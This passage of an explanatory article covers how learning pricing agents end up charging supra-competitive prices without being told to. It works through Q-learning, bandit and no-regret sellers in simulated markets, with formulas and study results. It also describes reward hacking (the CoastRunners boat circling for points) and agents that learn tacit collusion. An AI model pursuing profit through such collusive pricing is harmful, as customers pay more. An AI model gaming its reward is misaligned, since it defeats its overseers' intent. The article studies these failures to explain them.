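# Harmful strategies that optimizing agents learn without anyone intending them

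## What it means for an agent to learn a harmful strategy nobody intended

An optimizing agent is a program that chooses its actions to raise some number, such as profit, sales or points in a game. The person who sets it up picks the number, and the program works out how to raise it. Sometimes the method harms people who had no say in the matter, although neither the programmer nor the owner asked for that method or thought of it. Economists and computer scientists have studied this most closely in pricing, where learning programs have ended up charging customers more than the competitive price.

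Suppose two online shops sell similar headphones. Each owner installs a pricing agent that can change the price every hour and instructs it to maximize the shop's own profit, without mentioning the other shop. Each agent tries different prices, records the resulting profit and returns to the most profitable prices. Over time, both shops settle on prices well above what competition would have produced, even though the owners have never spoken and the agents have exchanged no information except their displayed prices.

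*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical case of this kind. Several retailers on one marketplace each tell a sales agent to maximize margin. Each agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and prices settle far above the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) produced this outcome in simulation with agents that were "not designed or instructed to collude".

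The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts, here the shop owner. A third party is anyone the agent's behaviour affects who is neither its principal nor its developer, here the customers. An externality is a cost that falls on third parties and does not enter the agent's objective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order changes a rival's revenue and perhaps the risks workers bear, though neither the rival nor the workers took part in delegating the task. Economists often reserve the word externality for costs that bypass prices, such as factory smoke, but the wider sense used here also covers the cost to customers who pay too much.

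### Three conditions and the cases that test them

An unintended strategy is one that an agent learned by optimizing and that no principal specified, requested or planned. Many such strategies hurt nobody. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move so far from accepted practice that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, and the move helped win the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 stories of learning systems that surprised the people who built them. A strategy counts as both harmful and unintended here only if the agent learned it, it harms a third party, and no principal specified or requested it.

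An agent can learn a harmful strategy in two ways. A program may acquire one slowly in training, as rewards shape its behaviour, or a finished language model may work one out during a task from an instruction such as "maximize profit". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes flaws that a model exploits during training from flaws that it exploits in a task after deployment. In both cases, the agent finds its own method of pursuing a goal set by the principal.

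When the members of a cartel code their agreement by hand, the software has not learned a harmful strategy that nobody intended. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, David Topkins and other sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace agreed on prices in 2013 and wrote code that made their pricing software follow the agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. The buyers of posters were in the same position as the buyers of headphones, but the software had learned nothing, because the sellers had chosen the result and programmed it in.

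Agents that exploit a faulty reward fail for a different reason. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but the people it let down were the researchers, who were both the agent's principals and its developers. Similarly, if a shop owner rewarded a pricing agent for units sold, the agent would sell headphones below cost, and the owner would lose money while the customers benefited.

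Malfunctions can be just as unwanted and far more expensive. On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faulted the firm for giving too little attention to possible malfunctions in its automated order router. Most of the damage fell on the principal, Knight Capital itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case that harms outsiders, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everyone else. Nobody requested this harm, but it came from a wrong setting rather than from optimization, and correcting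 the setting ends it. An agent adopts a learned strategy because it earned reward, so if the agent's memory were wiped and it started again with the same reward in the same market, it might well find the same strategy again.

The case is harder when an owner notices the strategy. One of the headphone sellers goes through the accounts, sees that both shops charge much more than they did a year ago, guesses the reason and leaves the agent running. All three conditions still hold, since the agent found the strategy by optimizing and the owner never asked for it. But the owner now knowingly profits from a harm that he or she could stop, and whether the law treats that knowledge as intent is a separate question. If the owner then copies the trained agent into a second shop because it keeps prices high, the owner intends the high prices in that shop.

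An intermediate case is an owner who trains twenty agents in simulation and deploys whichever earns the most. Nobody asked for high prices, and the owner may not know how the winning agent makes its money, but the owner did carry out a step of optimization by choosing the top earner. Under the conditions as worded, the strategy still counts as unintended, but only while the owner looks at the profits and not at the prices behind them.

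### Unintended does not mean unwelcome

The word "unintended" suggests an accident that the owner regrets. That fits the boat race well enough, since the score did not match what the researchers wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a policy, which maps what an agent observes to what it does, optimizes the reward the programmer implemented, whatever the designer had in mind. In the headphone market, however, the reward is the profit that the owner wants, and the agent delivers it.

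The usual way to fix a faulty reward is to rewrite it so that it follows the principal's wishes more closely. Here that would not help the customers, and it could leave them worse off if the old reward measured profit poorly. The conflict is between the owner and the customers, so matching the agent perfectly to its owner would not resolve it.

An owner is also less likely to notice a harmful strategy that makes money. Anyone who watched the boat circle in flames could see that something had gone wrong, but the shop owner sees rising profits, which a well-made pricing agent would also deliver. Reid and colleagues write that firms deploying agents typically gain from such behaviour while consumers lose, and that it can arise without the firm's knowledge. They conclude that a marketplace would have to impose controls on its sellers, since a seller who profits has little reason to adopt them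 alone.

Software can learn a harmful strategy without being hostile or consciously intending harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with much larger harms, makes the general argument that an optimization process can favour damaging actions merely because its decision criterion leaves out the damage.

### How a pricing agent learns

Most simulated sellers in this field use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In each period the agent observes a state, such as the prices both shops charged last time, then takes an action by setting its own price, and receives its profit as the reward. Over many periods it shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.

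An agent that always repeated its best price so far might never find a better one, so the programmer makes it experiment, which is called exploration. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimated value. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink steadily, so their sellers began by pricing at random and ended by repeating what they had learned. Exploration costs money while it lasts. It also disturbs the other shop's agent, which has to learn from a market that keeps changing.

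Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is among the simplest versions. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action, and after each period it revises a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( π + δ · max Q(s′, a′) )

Here s is the state the agent was in and a is the price it chose. Q(s, a) is its estimate of all the profit, present and future, from choosing a in s and then pricing as well as it knows how. The agent earned profit π and moved to state s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for s′ across every price a′ the agent could charge. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a unit of profit next period counts relative to a unit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far new evidence moves the old estimate. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry.

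With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a seller that earns 0.322 in every period forever by keeping its price where it is earns a discounted total of 0.322 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.44. If the entry for keeping the price is 6.00 and is the highest for its state, one update changes it to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.003, which is less than one percent of the way from 6.00 to 6.44. Q-learning is slow because an update can move an estimate this little and changes only one entry in a table that may hold thousands.

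Apart from the next state, the only market input to this equation is π, the seller's own profit. Two prices that earn the same profit now and later therefore have the same value in the table, even if one costs customers much more. That extra cost to customers is an externality, and the equation leaves it out.

### A market with two sellers

Calvano and colleagues ran their experiment in a small artificial market that later studies have taken over as a standard. Two sellers each make a product of quality a = 2 at a cost of c = 1 per unit. Every customer buys from one seller, buys from the other, or buys nothing. Tastes differ, so a seller with a slightly higher price loses some of its customers and keeps the rest. The logit formula, a common model of such choices, gives the share of customers who buy from seller 1:

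q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / ( exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

The two prices are p₁ and p₂. The differentiation parameter μ = 0.25 measures how unlike the products seem to customers; the smaller it is, the more readily they switch for a small saving. The outside option, buying nothing, has the value a₀ = 0, which still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator and so draws customers away as prices rise. The model needs this option because, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) explains, total sales would never fall without it, and the two sellers together could gain from raising prices without limit. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − c) · q₁.

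The competitive price is the price at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price in a single round, which economists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A seller that takes its rival's price as given maximizes profit where p − c = μ / (1 − q). Both sellers satisfy this condition at a price of about 1.473, where each sells to 47 percent of customers. This competitive price is 47 percent above cost because the products differ.

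The monopoly price maximizes the two sellers' combined profit. It satisfies p − c = μ / (1 − 2q), which gives about 1.925. The 2 appears because a pair pricing as one firm loses only the customers who stop buying altogether, while a seller on its own also loses those who switch to its rival. The pair's most profitable price is therefore higher. Any price above 1.473 is supra-competitive, however the sellers arrived at it.

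The collusion index places an average price on the scale between these two benchmarks, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in this market and found a mean index of 0.668. An index of 0.67 corresponds to a price of about 1.776. The table compares that outcome with the two benchmarks, per period and per potential customer. Consumer surplus is the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. In the logit model, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator above. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) applies the same formula to markets of language models.

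| | Competitive price | Index of 0.67 | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.776 | 1.925 |
| Customers who buy from either seller | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.444 | 0.327 |
| Consumer surplus plus both profits | 1.161 | 1.088 | 1.002 |

The units are arbitrary. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that, in the same market, multiplying quality, cost, differentiation and the outside option by one factor multiplies every price and profit by that factor and leaves demand at the rescaled prices unchanged. If the figures are in dollars and there are 1,000 potential customers, then when the price rises from $1.473 to $1.776, the sellers together gain about $198 a period and the customers lose about $271.

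The missing 73 dollars come from sales that no longer happen. About 112 customers stop buying, although most of them would have paid more than the product costs to make. The sellers lose a margin of 47 cents on each of those sales, about 53 dollars in all, and the customers who stop buying lose about 20 dollars' worth of benefit. The roughly 831 customers who still buy each pay about 30 cents more, or about 252 dollars in all. Most of the harm is a transfer from buyers to sellers, and about a quarter of it is value that nobody receives.

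### One outcome, two scores

Studies also measure collusion by profit. Calvano and colleagues report a profit gain, which is the sellers' profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also uses the name "collusion index", but for a profit-based measure of this kind. For the outcome in the middle column of the table, the price index is 0.67, while the profit index is (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.87.

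The gap comes from the shape of the profit curve. Joint profit peaks at the monopoly price, and the curve is almost flat near that peak because a slightly higher price earns more on each sale but loses nearly as much in missed sales. The curve is steep near the competitive price, so sellers who raise prices halfway to the monopoly price already collect 71 percent of the extra profit. The last third of the price increase adds only 13 percent. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different simulated market. When consumers faced no search costs, the algorithms achieved roughly 60 percent of the possible price rise and 80 percent of the possible profit rise.

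The price index of 0.668 in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and the 85 percent profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment describe nearly the same prices, so the lower figure does not mean that the newer sellers colluded much less. The price index is the better guide to customer harm in this example, since at 0.67 customers have lost about 70 percent of what a full monopoly would take from them. Above the monopoly price, the profit measure can mislead badly, because profit falls as prices rise further and the low score looks like competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports runs in which language-model sellers froze at a price of 3.00, far above the price that maximizes profit. Those runs pulled average consumer surplus in that market below its monopoly level.

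Neither seller would choose a price of 1.776 if the market opened for only one round. If one seller cut its price to about 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.776, it would earn 0.354 in that round instead of 0.322, and the rival's profit would drop to about 0.23. The trained agents pass up that gain every round. Either they have learned that a price cut costs more later than it brings in now, or they have never learned that a cut would raise their profit in the current round.

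## Why separate learners can end up at high prices: the theory

Theories of algorithmic pricing explain high prices in two main ways. In the first, each seller keeps its price high because its rival would retaliate against a cut with cuts of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have neither communicated nor agreed. In the second, prices stay high without retaliation, either because the agents misjudge what a cut would earn or because one agent adapts to the other in a way that happens to benefit both.

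### Retaliation in a repeated game

Suppose both headphone sellers start at the monopoly price and follow the same rule. Each charges the monopoly price if both charged it in the previous round, and otherwise charges the competitive price. If either seller cuts its price, the punishment never ends, because each round of low prices triggers another. This is the simplest reward-punishment scheme, a pattern of play that keeps prices high because retaliation makes any cut unprofitable.

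Whether the rule deters a cut depends on three profits per round. Let π_C be a seller's profit at the shared high price, π_D its profit in the one round when it undercuts a rival that has not yet reacted, and π_N its profit at the competitive price. With the discount factor δ, keeping the high price forever is worth

π_C / (1 − δ)

and cutting it now is worth

π_D + δ · π_N / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the cut does not pay when

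δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cutting the price. The denominator is how much profit falls between the round of the cut and the punishment rounds that follow.

In the two-seller market, each seller earns 0.3375 at the monopoly price of 1.925. If the rival keeps that price, a seller earns the most by cutting its own to about 1.662, which wins 62 percent of all customers and earns 0.4117. Competitive profit is 0.2229. The threshold for δ is therefore (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. At δ = 0.95, keeping the monopoly price is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth 4.65. At δ = 0.30, cutting is worth slightly more than keeping it, 0.507 compared with 0.482.

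A lower collusive price is easier to sustain. At 1.776, where the collusion index is 0.67, the threshold for δ falls to about 0.24. The punishment also does not have to last forever. At δ = 0.95, a seller that cuts its price gains 0.074 but loses about 0.109 in discounted profit from a single round at the competitive price. The threat is credible because neither seller can do better in a punishment round by charging a different price.

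Firms that reprice by software meet this condition easily. For an owner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the monopoly price would hold unless the rival took about 19 years to respond. The argument only works if the sellers don't know which round will be the last. If they did, each would cut its price in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

All this shows only that such play is possible. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, summarize what game theorists call folk theorems, which show that any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. This includes the competitive price and everything between it and the monopoly price, so the theorems do not predict which of these prices two sellers will reach.

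They also assume that each seller already follows its rule and knows how the other would respond. A learning agent starts with a table of arbitrary numbers. To learn a reward-punishment scheme, it needs a memory of past prices and must give some weight to future profit. It must also cut its price, lose profit later as a result, and attribute the loss to the cut. But the cut brings that punishment only if its rival has already learned to retaliate, and the rival faces the same problem. The sellers of Calvano and colleagues do base their prices on last round's prices, which is enough memory for the rule above. Experiments are needed to show whether they learn anything like it.

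### Errors that two learners share

An agent with no memory of past prices cannot punish anyone, and an agent that ignores future profit has no reason to fear punishment. Pairs of such agents can still settle on high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how with a market in which two sellers have no costs and can charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower price, all from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split sales if they tie. Each seller's profit is then:

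| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.5 earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose two ε-greedy Q-learners without memory play this game, and both are charging 2. Each earns 1 a round, so its estimate for that price settles near 1. Occasionally an agent tries 0.5 at random and earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 rises until it passes its estimate for 2 and the agent switches to 0.5. Its rival, still charging 2, then sells nothing, so it lowers its own estimate for 2 and switches too.

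When both agents charge 0.5, each earns only 0.625, and their estimates for 0.5 fall fast because they charge it in nearly every round. Their estimates for 2 hardly change because they now try that price only by accident. Once the estimate for 0.5 drops below the estimate for 2, both agents go back to 2 at almost the same moment, before they can find out that it earns nothing against a rival charging 0.5.

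Each agent in effect compares the profit of 1 it earns when both charge 2 with the profit of 0.625 it earns when both charge 0.5, so the higher price looks better. To compare the prices correctly, it would have to hold its rival's price fixed. The agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so the errors in their estimates are correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

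More exploration would expose the error, though it can take an implausible amount. In a related game, two players each hold 2 dollars and can keep the money or invest it in a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then shared equally. Keeping the money always pays the individual more, and both would be better off if both invested. For players who start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that joint investment can persist as long as

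ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g)

At g = 1.8 the right-hand side is two-thirds, so the players would have to act at random about two-thirds of the time before the pattern became impossible. Studies usually set ε at 0.1 or less. The proof treats learning as a smooth process in continuous time, but simulations in discrete rounds show the same alternation, with irregular timing.

The error disappears if an agent updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which it can do by working out after each round what its other prices would have earned. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) tested this difference in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Each unit costs the seller 2, customers pay at most 10, and an agent can charge any of 100 evenly spaced prices. The agents have no memory and put no weight on future profit. They always charge the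 price with the highest estimate, but their starting estimates are all higher than any profit the market could yield, so they try many prices before they settle.

When agents updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged, they settled at a median price of 8.34 across 100 runs, and never below 5.06. When they also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, all 100 runs reached 2.13, one of the two competitive prices in this market, after about 105 rounds. Two sellers sharing the market at 8.34 earn about 3.17 each, but one that cut its price by a single step, about 0.1, would earn roughly 6.24. The agents don't make this cut because their estimates for slightly lower prices date from earlier rounds, when the rival was charging a different price.

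Asker and colleagues doubt that a real firm's software would have so little information, since even a shopkeeper knows that a lower price would have sold more. When they gave the agents only the fact that demand falls as price rises, prices dropped much further than they had with random experimentation. With five sellers instead of two, the high prices nearly vanished. They also tested agents that had memory and valued the future. These agents' prices stayed above the competitive level even with full counterfactual updates, though well below the level they reached without them. A comparison with memoryless agents indicated that much of the remaining markup was unrelated to punishment, so a simulated market can contain both retaliation and estimation error.

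### Treating a rival's price as noise

Some pricing software never looks at competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of the best-selling product on Amazon used algorithms that took rivals' prices into account. They studied sellers that each run a multi-armed bandit, a program that treats every possible price as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. A standard version, called UCB for upper confidence bound, gives each price a score and charges the price with the highest:

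score = average profit so far + √(2 · ln t / n)

Here t is the round and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The square-root term is a bonus for prices the seller has seldom tried. UCB finds the best price for a monopolist. With a competitor, however, the profit from each price changes whenever the rival changes its own price, and the program treats these changes as random noise.

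Hansen and colleagues prove that with two prices and no randomness in demand, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero. Each seller tries each price once in the first two rounds. Whether they use the same order or opposite orders, they finish round two with identical records. Identical records produce identical scores, so from round three onwards the two sellers always charge the same price, although neither can see the other. They therefore learn only what happens when both prices are high or both are low, and the high price looks better.

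Random demand keeps the two sellers from moving in lockstep, because it gives them different luck and so different records. In one set of simulations, sellers chose among 91 prices, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when demand was very noisy and 0.75 when it had almost no noise. The sellers ended within a cent of each other in 3 percent of the very noisy runs and 69 percent of the runs with almost no noise.

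When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with an ε-greedy rule, exploration in only 1 percent of rounds was enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. But random exploration does not always prevent high prices, since the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe persists under far more of it. The learning rules may explain the different results. The ε-greedy sellers in Hansen's market average all the profits they have ever earned at a price, whereas a Q-learner with a constant learning rate keeps replacing old evidence with new. The games also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

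When sellers' prices are correlated, a seller can underestimate how many sales it loses by raising its own price, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In these simulations, a seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9 · (own price) + 0.6 · (rival's price). If the two prices always move together, a seller that raises its price by 0.10 sees sales fall by 0.03 instead of the 0.09 it would lose if only its own price rose. It therefore estimates its demand as 0.48 − 0.3 · (own price) and picks the price that maximizes profit under that estimate, which is 0.80, the monopoly price. If both sellers vary their prices equally and with correlation r, these estimates lead them to settle at a price of 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6r), which is 0.40 with no correlation and 0.53 with a correlation of one half.

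*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, May 2026) shows that the correlation can arise even among sellers that start out experimenting independently. In its model, firms charge random prices for a while, then repeatedly fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales and charge the price that would be most profitable on that curve. Many firms price in roughly this way. Suppose two of them begin at similar prices below the competitive level. Both firms' curves lead them to raise their prices. Because the prices rise together, each firm underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, and raises its price again.

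Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the competitive level whenever the firms' average starting prices are on the same side of that level and close enough together. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible starting points meet this condition. If the firms start from the same average price and their early experiments are small, prices rise to the monopoly level from any start below the competitive price, and stay where they are if they start between the competitive and monopoly prices. In simulations based on estimates of demand for rental housing in Greater Boston, with differentiated products and nonlinear demand, prices still quickly rose above the competitive benchmark.

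Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, dispute how widely this applies. In their model too, sellers that ignore rivals can end up at almost any price from near-competitive to near-monopoly if their experiments fade over time. But if every seller keeps randomly varying its price at an undiminished rate, the correlation disappears and prices converge to the competitive level. Sellers have a reason to do this, since the one whose prices vary most learns its demand best and each gains by experimenting more than the others.

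Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller that includes rivals' prices in its demand model always earns more than one that does not. A firm free to choose would therefore include them, and once all firms do, prices are competitive. This is a good argument against deliberately ignoring rivals, but it applies less to firms that cannot observe rivals' prices cheaply, or that stop experimenting because random prices cost them revenue.

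### What a no-regret guarantee covers

The agents in the last two sections fail by a standard that computer scientists call regret: how much more an agent would have earned by always playing its best fixed alternative in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round. For a pricing agent it is

regret = (profit from the best single price over n rounds − profit actually earned) / n

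where the first term takes the rival's prices as they were. Two Q-learners that have charged 2 for 100 rounds in the two-price market have earned 100 each. Against the same rival prices, a constant 0.5 would have earned 125, so each has a regret of 0.25 per round.

An algorithm is no-regret if this number shrinks to zero over time against any sequence of rival prices. One simple example is exponential weights, which picks prices at random and gives a higher probability to prices that would have earned more in the past. With k possible prices and a maximum profit of h per round, Hartline shows that its expected regret is at most 2h · √(ln k / n), which is about 4 percent of h for 100 prices and 10,000 rounds. Hartline also proves that no algorithm can have such a guarantee without using randomness. UCB's guarantee assumes that the profit from each price is drawn from a fixed distribution,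 which isn't true when a competitor is also learning.

Ordinary no-regret learning does not guarantee that sellers will compete prices down, even though a seller that keeps its price high when it could undercut its rival accumulates a lot of regret. When both sellers have vanishing regret, play settles into a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern in which neither would gain by committing in advance to one fixed price. Some of these patterns include high prices.

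Swap regret is a stricter standard. An agent has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing one of the prices it used with another in every round where it used that price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite proofs by Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and by Chassang and Ortner (2023) that if two sellers both have vanishing swap regret, the average price converges to the competitive one. They also prove that many common no-regret algorithms, including exponential weights, reach competitive prices when both sellers use them and the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

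The same paper then shows that this result depends heavily on both sellers using no-regret algorithms. Suppose one seller deploys such an algorithm, and a second seller arrives later and looks for the strategy that earns it the most against that algorithm. Costs are zero, the cheaper seller takes all sales, and customers buy one unit at any price up to 1, so the competitive price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1.

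Suppose the second seller ignores its rival and draws a new random price between 0 and 1 each round. If the first seller charges p, it wins the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p · (1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. Its algorithm learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round. The second seller wins the other half of the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price almost to zero.

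The second seller can do better by mixing prices between about 0.37 and 1, weighted so that every price in that range is equally profitable for its rival. A slight change to the weights then leads the rival's algorithm to choose the top of the range. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that each seller then earns about 0.37 and customers pay about 0.74. If the rival's algorithm also has vanishing swap regret, neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm.

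This contradicts a common view among economists. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, had argued that high prices come either from a reward-punishment scheme or from "a failure to optimize". Here the second seller's prices don't respond to anything, so they cannot carry a threat, and both sellers are doing as well as they can. The second seller can fairly be said to refrain from undercutting because the algorithm would lower its price too, so the algorithm's ordinary adjustment partly serves as a threat. But neither seller uses retaliatory code, so a rule banning such code would not apply.

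The guarantee and the counterexample are compatible because their assumptions about the second seller differ. In the guarantee, that seller also has vanishing swap regret. In the counterexample, it maximizes profit over the whole run, including the effect of its prices on what its rival learns. Its regret is large, because with the rival's price near 1, a fixed price just below it would have earned close to 1 a round instead of 0.37. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so any restraint adds to it. For the same reason, a patient seller in a reward-punishment scheme at the monopoly price has positive regret, 0.074 a round in the logit market. This is also why some proposals for auditing pricing software rely on regret.

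The figure of 0.74 needs some caution because it comes from numerical calculation, and the proofs guarantee only a small fraction of monopoly revenue. The model also fixes total demand, so the sellers as a group lose no customers to higher prices until prices pass 1, unlike sellers in the logit market.

### What should follow a forced price cut

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen if an experimenter makes one seller cut its price for one round and then lets it price freely again.

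| What holds the price up | The rival's response | Does the cut pay? | What should lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-punishment scheme | Cuts its own price soon afterwards | No, the later losses outweigh the gain | Hiding past prices, or making agents ignore future profit |
| Shared errors of memoryless Q-learners | None, if learning is switched off | Yes | Counterfactual updates, or far more exploration |
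| Demand estimates that leave out rivals | Sees lower sales and adjusts its estimate slightly | Yes | Lasting independent price experiments, or adding rivals' prices to the model |
| A no-regret algorithm facing a fixed mix of prices | The algorithm barely moves after one cut; the fixed mix never does | Only for the seller with the fixed mix | Vanishing swap regret on both sides |

Researchers have tested trained agents with such forced price cuts, and the results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the agents keep learning during the test, coupled Q-learners may both drop their prices and later return to the old level, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an outsider cannot distinguish this behavior from that of a cartel whose members observe one another imperfectly.

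Switching learning off removes that problem, but a forced price cut then takes the agents into situations they rarely met in training. The entries in their tables for those situations may be left over from early exploration, so a low price there can look like retaliation by accident. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) cites Lopes de Moraes and De Losso for the point that such tests on frozen policies cannot clearly identify deterrence. Changing the agents' patience gives a cleaner comparison. No punishment can deter an agent that puts zero weight on the future, so retaliation cannot explain the median price of 8.34 that Asker and colleagues found among such agents.

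## Simulated markets with reinforcement-learning sellers

Theory does not establish which prices two learning sellers will reach or how long they will take. Researchers therefore simulate such sellers in markets simple enough that the competitive and monopoly prices can be calculated in advance. Most start from the experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, in which two Q-learning sellers compete in the logit market with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925.

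### Fifteen prices and a memory of one round

Each seller in that experiment chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97 and remembers only what both sellers charged in the last round. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of last prices and 15 responses to each, so a seller's table has 3,375 entries. Every entry starts at the discounted profit (with a discount factor of 0.95) the seller would earn by charging that entry's price forever against a rival that prices at random.

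In round t a seller explores, picking a price at random, with probability

ε = e^(−βt)

In the version that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, β is 0.000004 and the learning rate α is 0.15. The chance of a random price is then 67 percent in round 100,000, 14 percent by round 500,000 and 2 percent by round 1,000,000. Random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times.

A session ends when neither seller has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds if that never happens. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. Nearly all the sessions settled, taking from 400,000 to several million rounds.

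The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the combination, and 85 percent in the closely studied version. The sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of that version's sessions, most often 1.78. In another 37 percent, each seller kept to a different constant price, and in the rest, prices cycled, usually between two values.

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time:

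| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers, steady demand | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Small random swings in demand | 80% |
| Larger random swings in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Some of the drop in profit gain with more sellers comes from poorer learning. A third seller raises the number of table entries to about 50,000 and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and lowered their learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent.

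When the simulated sellers had unequal costs, they settled on prices that favoured the less efficient one. Maximizing their combined profit would have meant shifting sales to the seller with lower costs, but the other would then have lost out, and the sellers could not compensate each other with payments. When one seller's costs were twice its rival's, its profit relative to the competitive level ended up about 27 percent higher than the rival's.

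With the larger demand swings, the share of customers who buy when both sellers charge 1.776 moves between 64 and 93 percent from round to round. The sellers set their prices before they know what the share will be.

The sellers began with no knowledge of the market, but the experimenters used their own knowledge to choose the price range. It extended only 3 percent below the competitive price and 2 percent above the monopoly price. A seller picking at random from this range would charge 1.70 on average, already halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When Calvano and colleagues extended the range down to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 60 percent. A real firm would have to find a sensible range itself, and its mistakes could be expensive.

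### Sellers who take turns

Real shops seldom change their prices at the same time. In Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make, and customers buy 1 − p units from whichever seller charges the lower price p. Each seller chooses among seven prices from 0 to 1 and looks only at its rival's current price, so its Q-table has only 49 entries.

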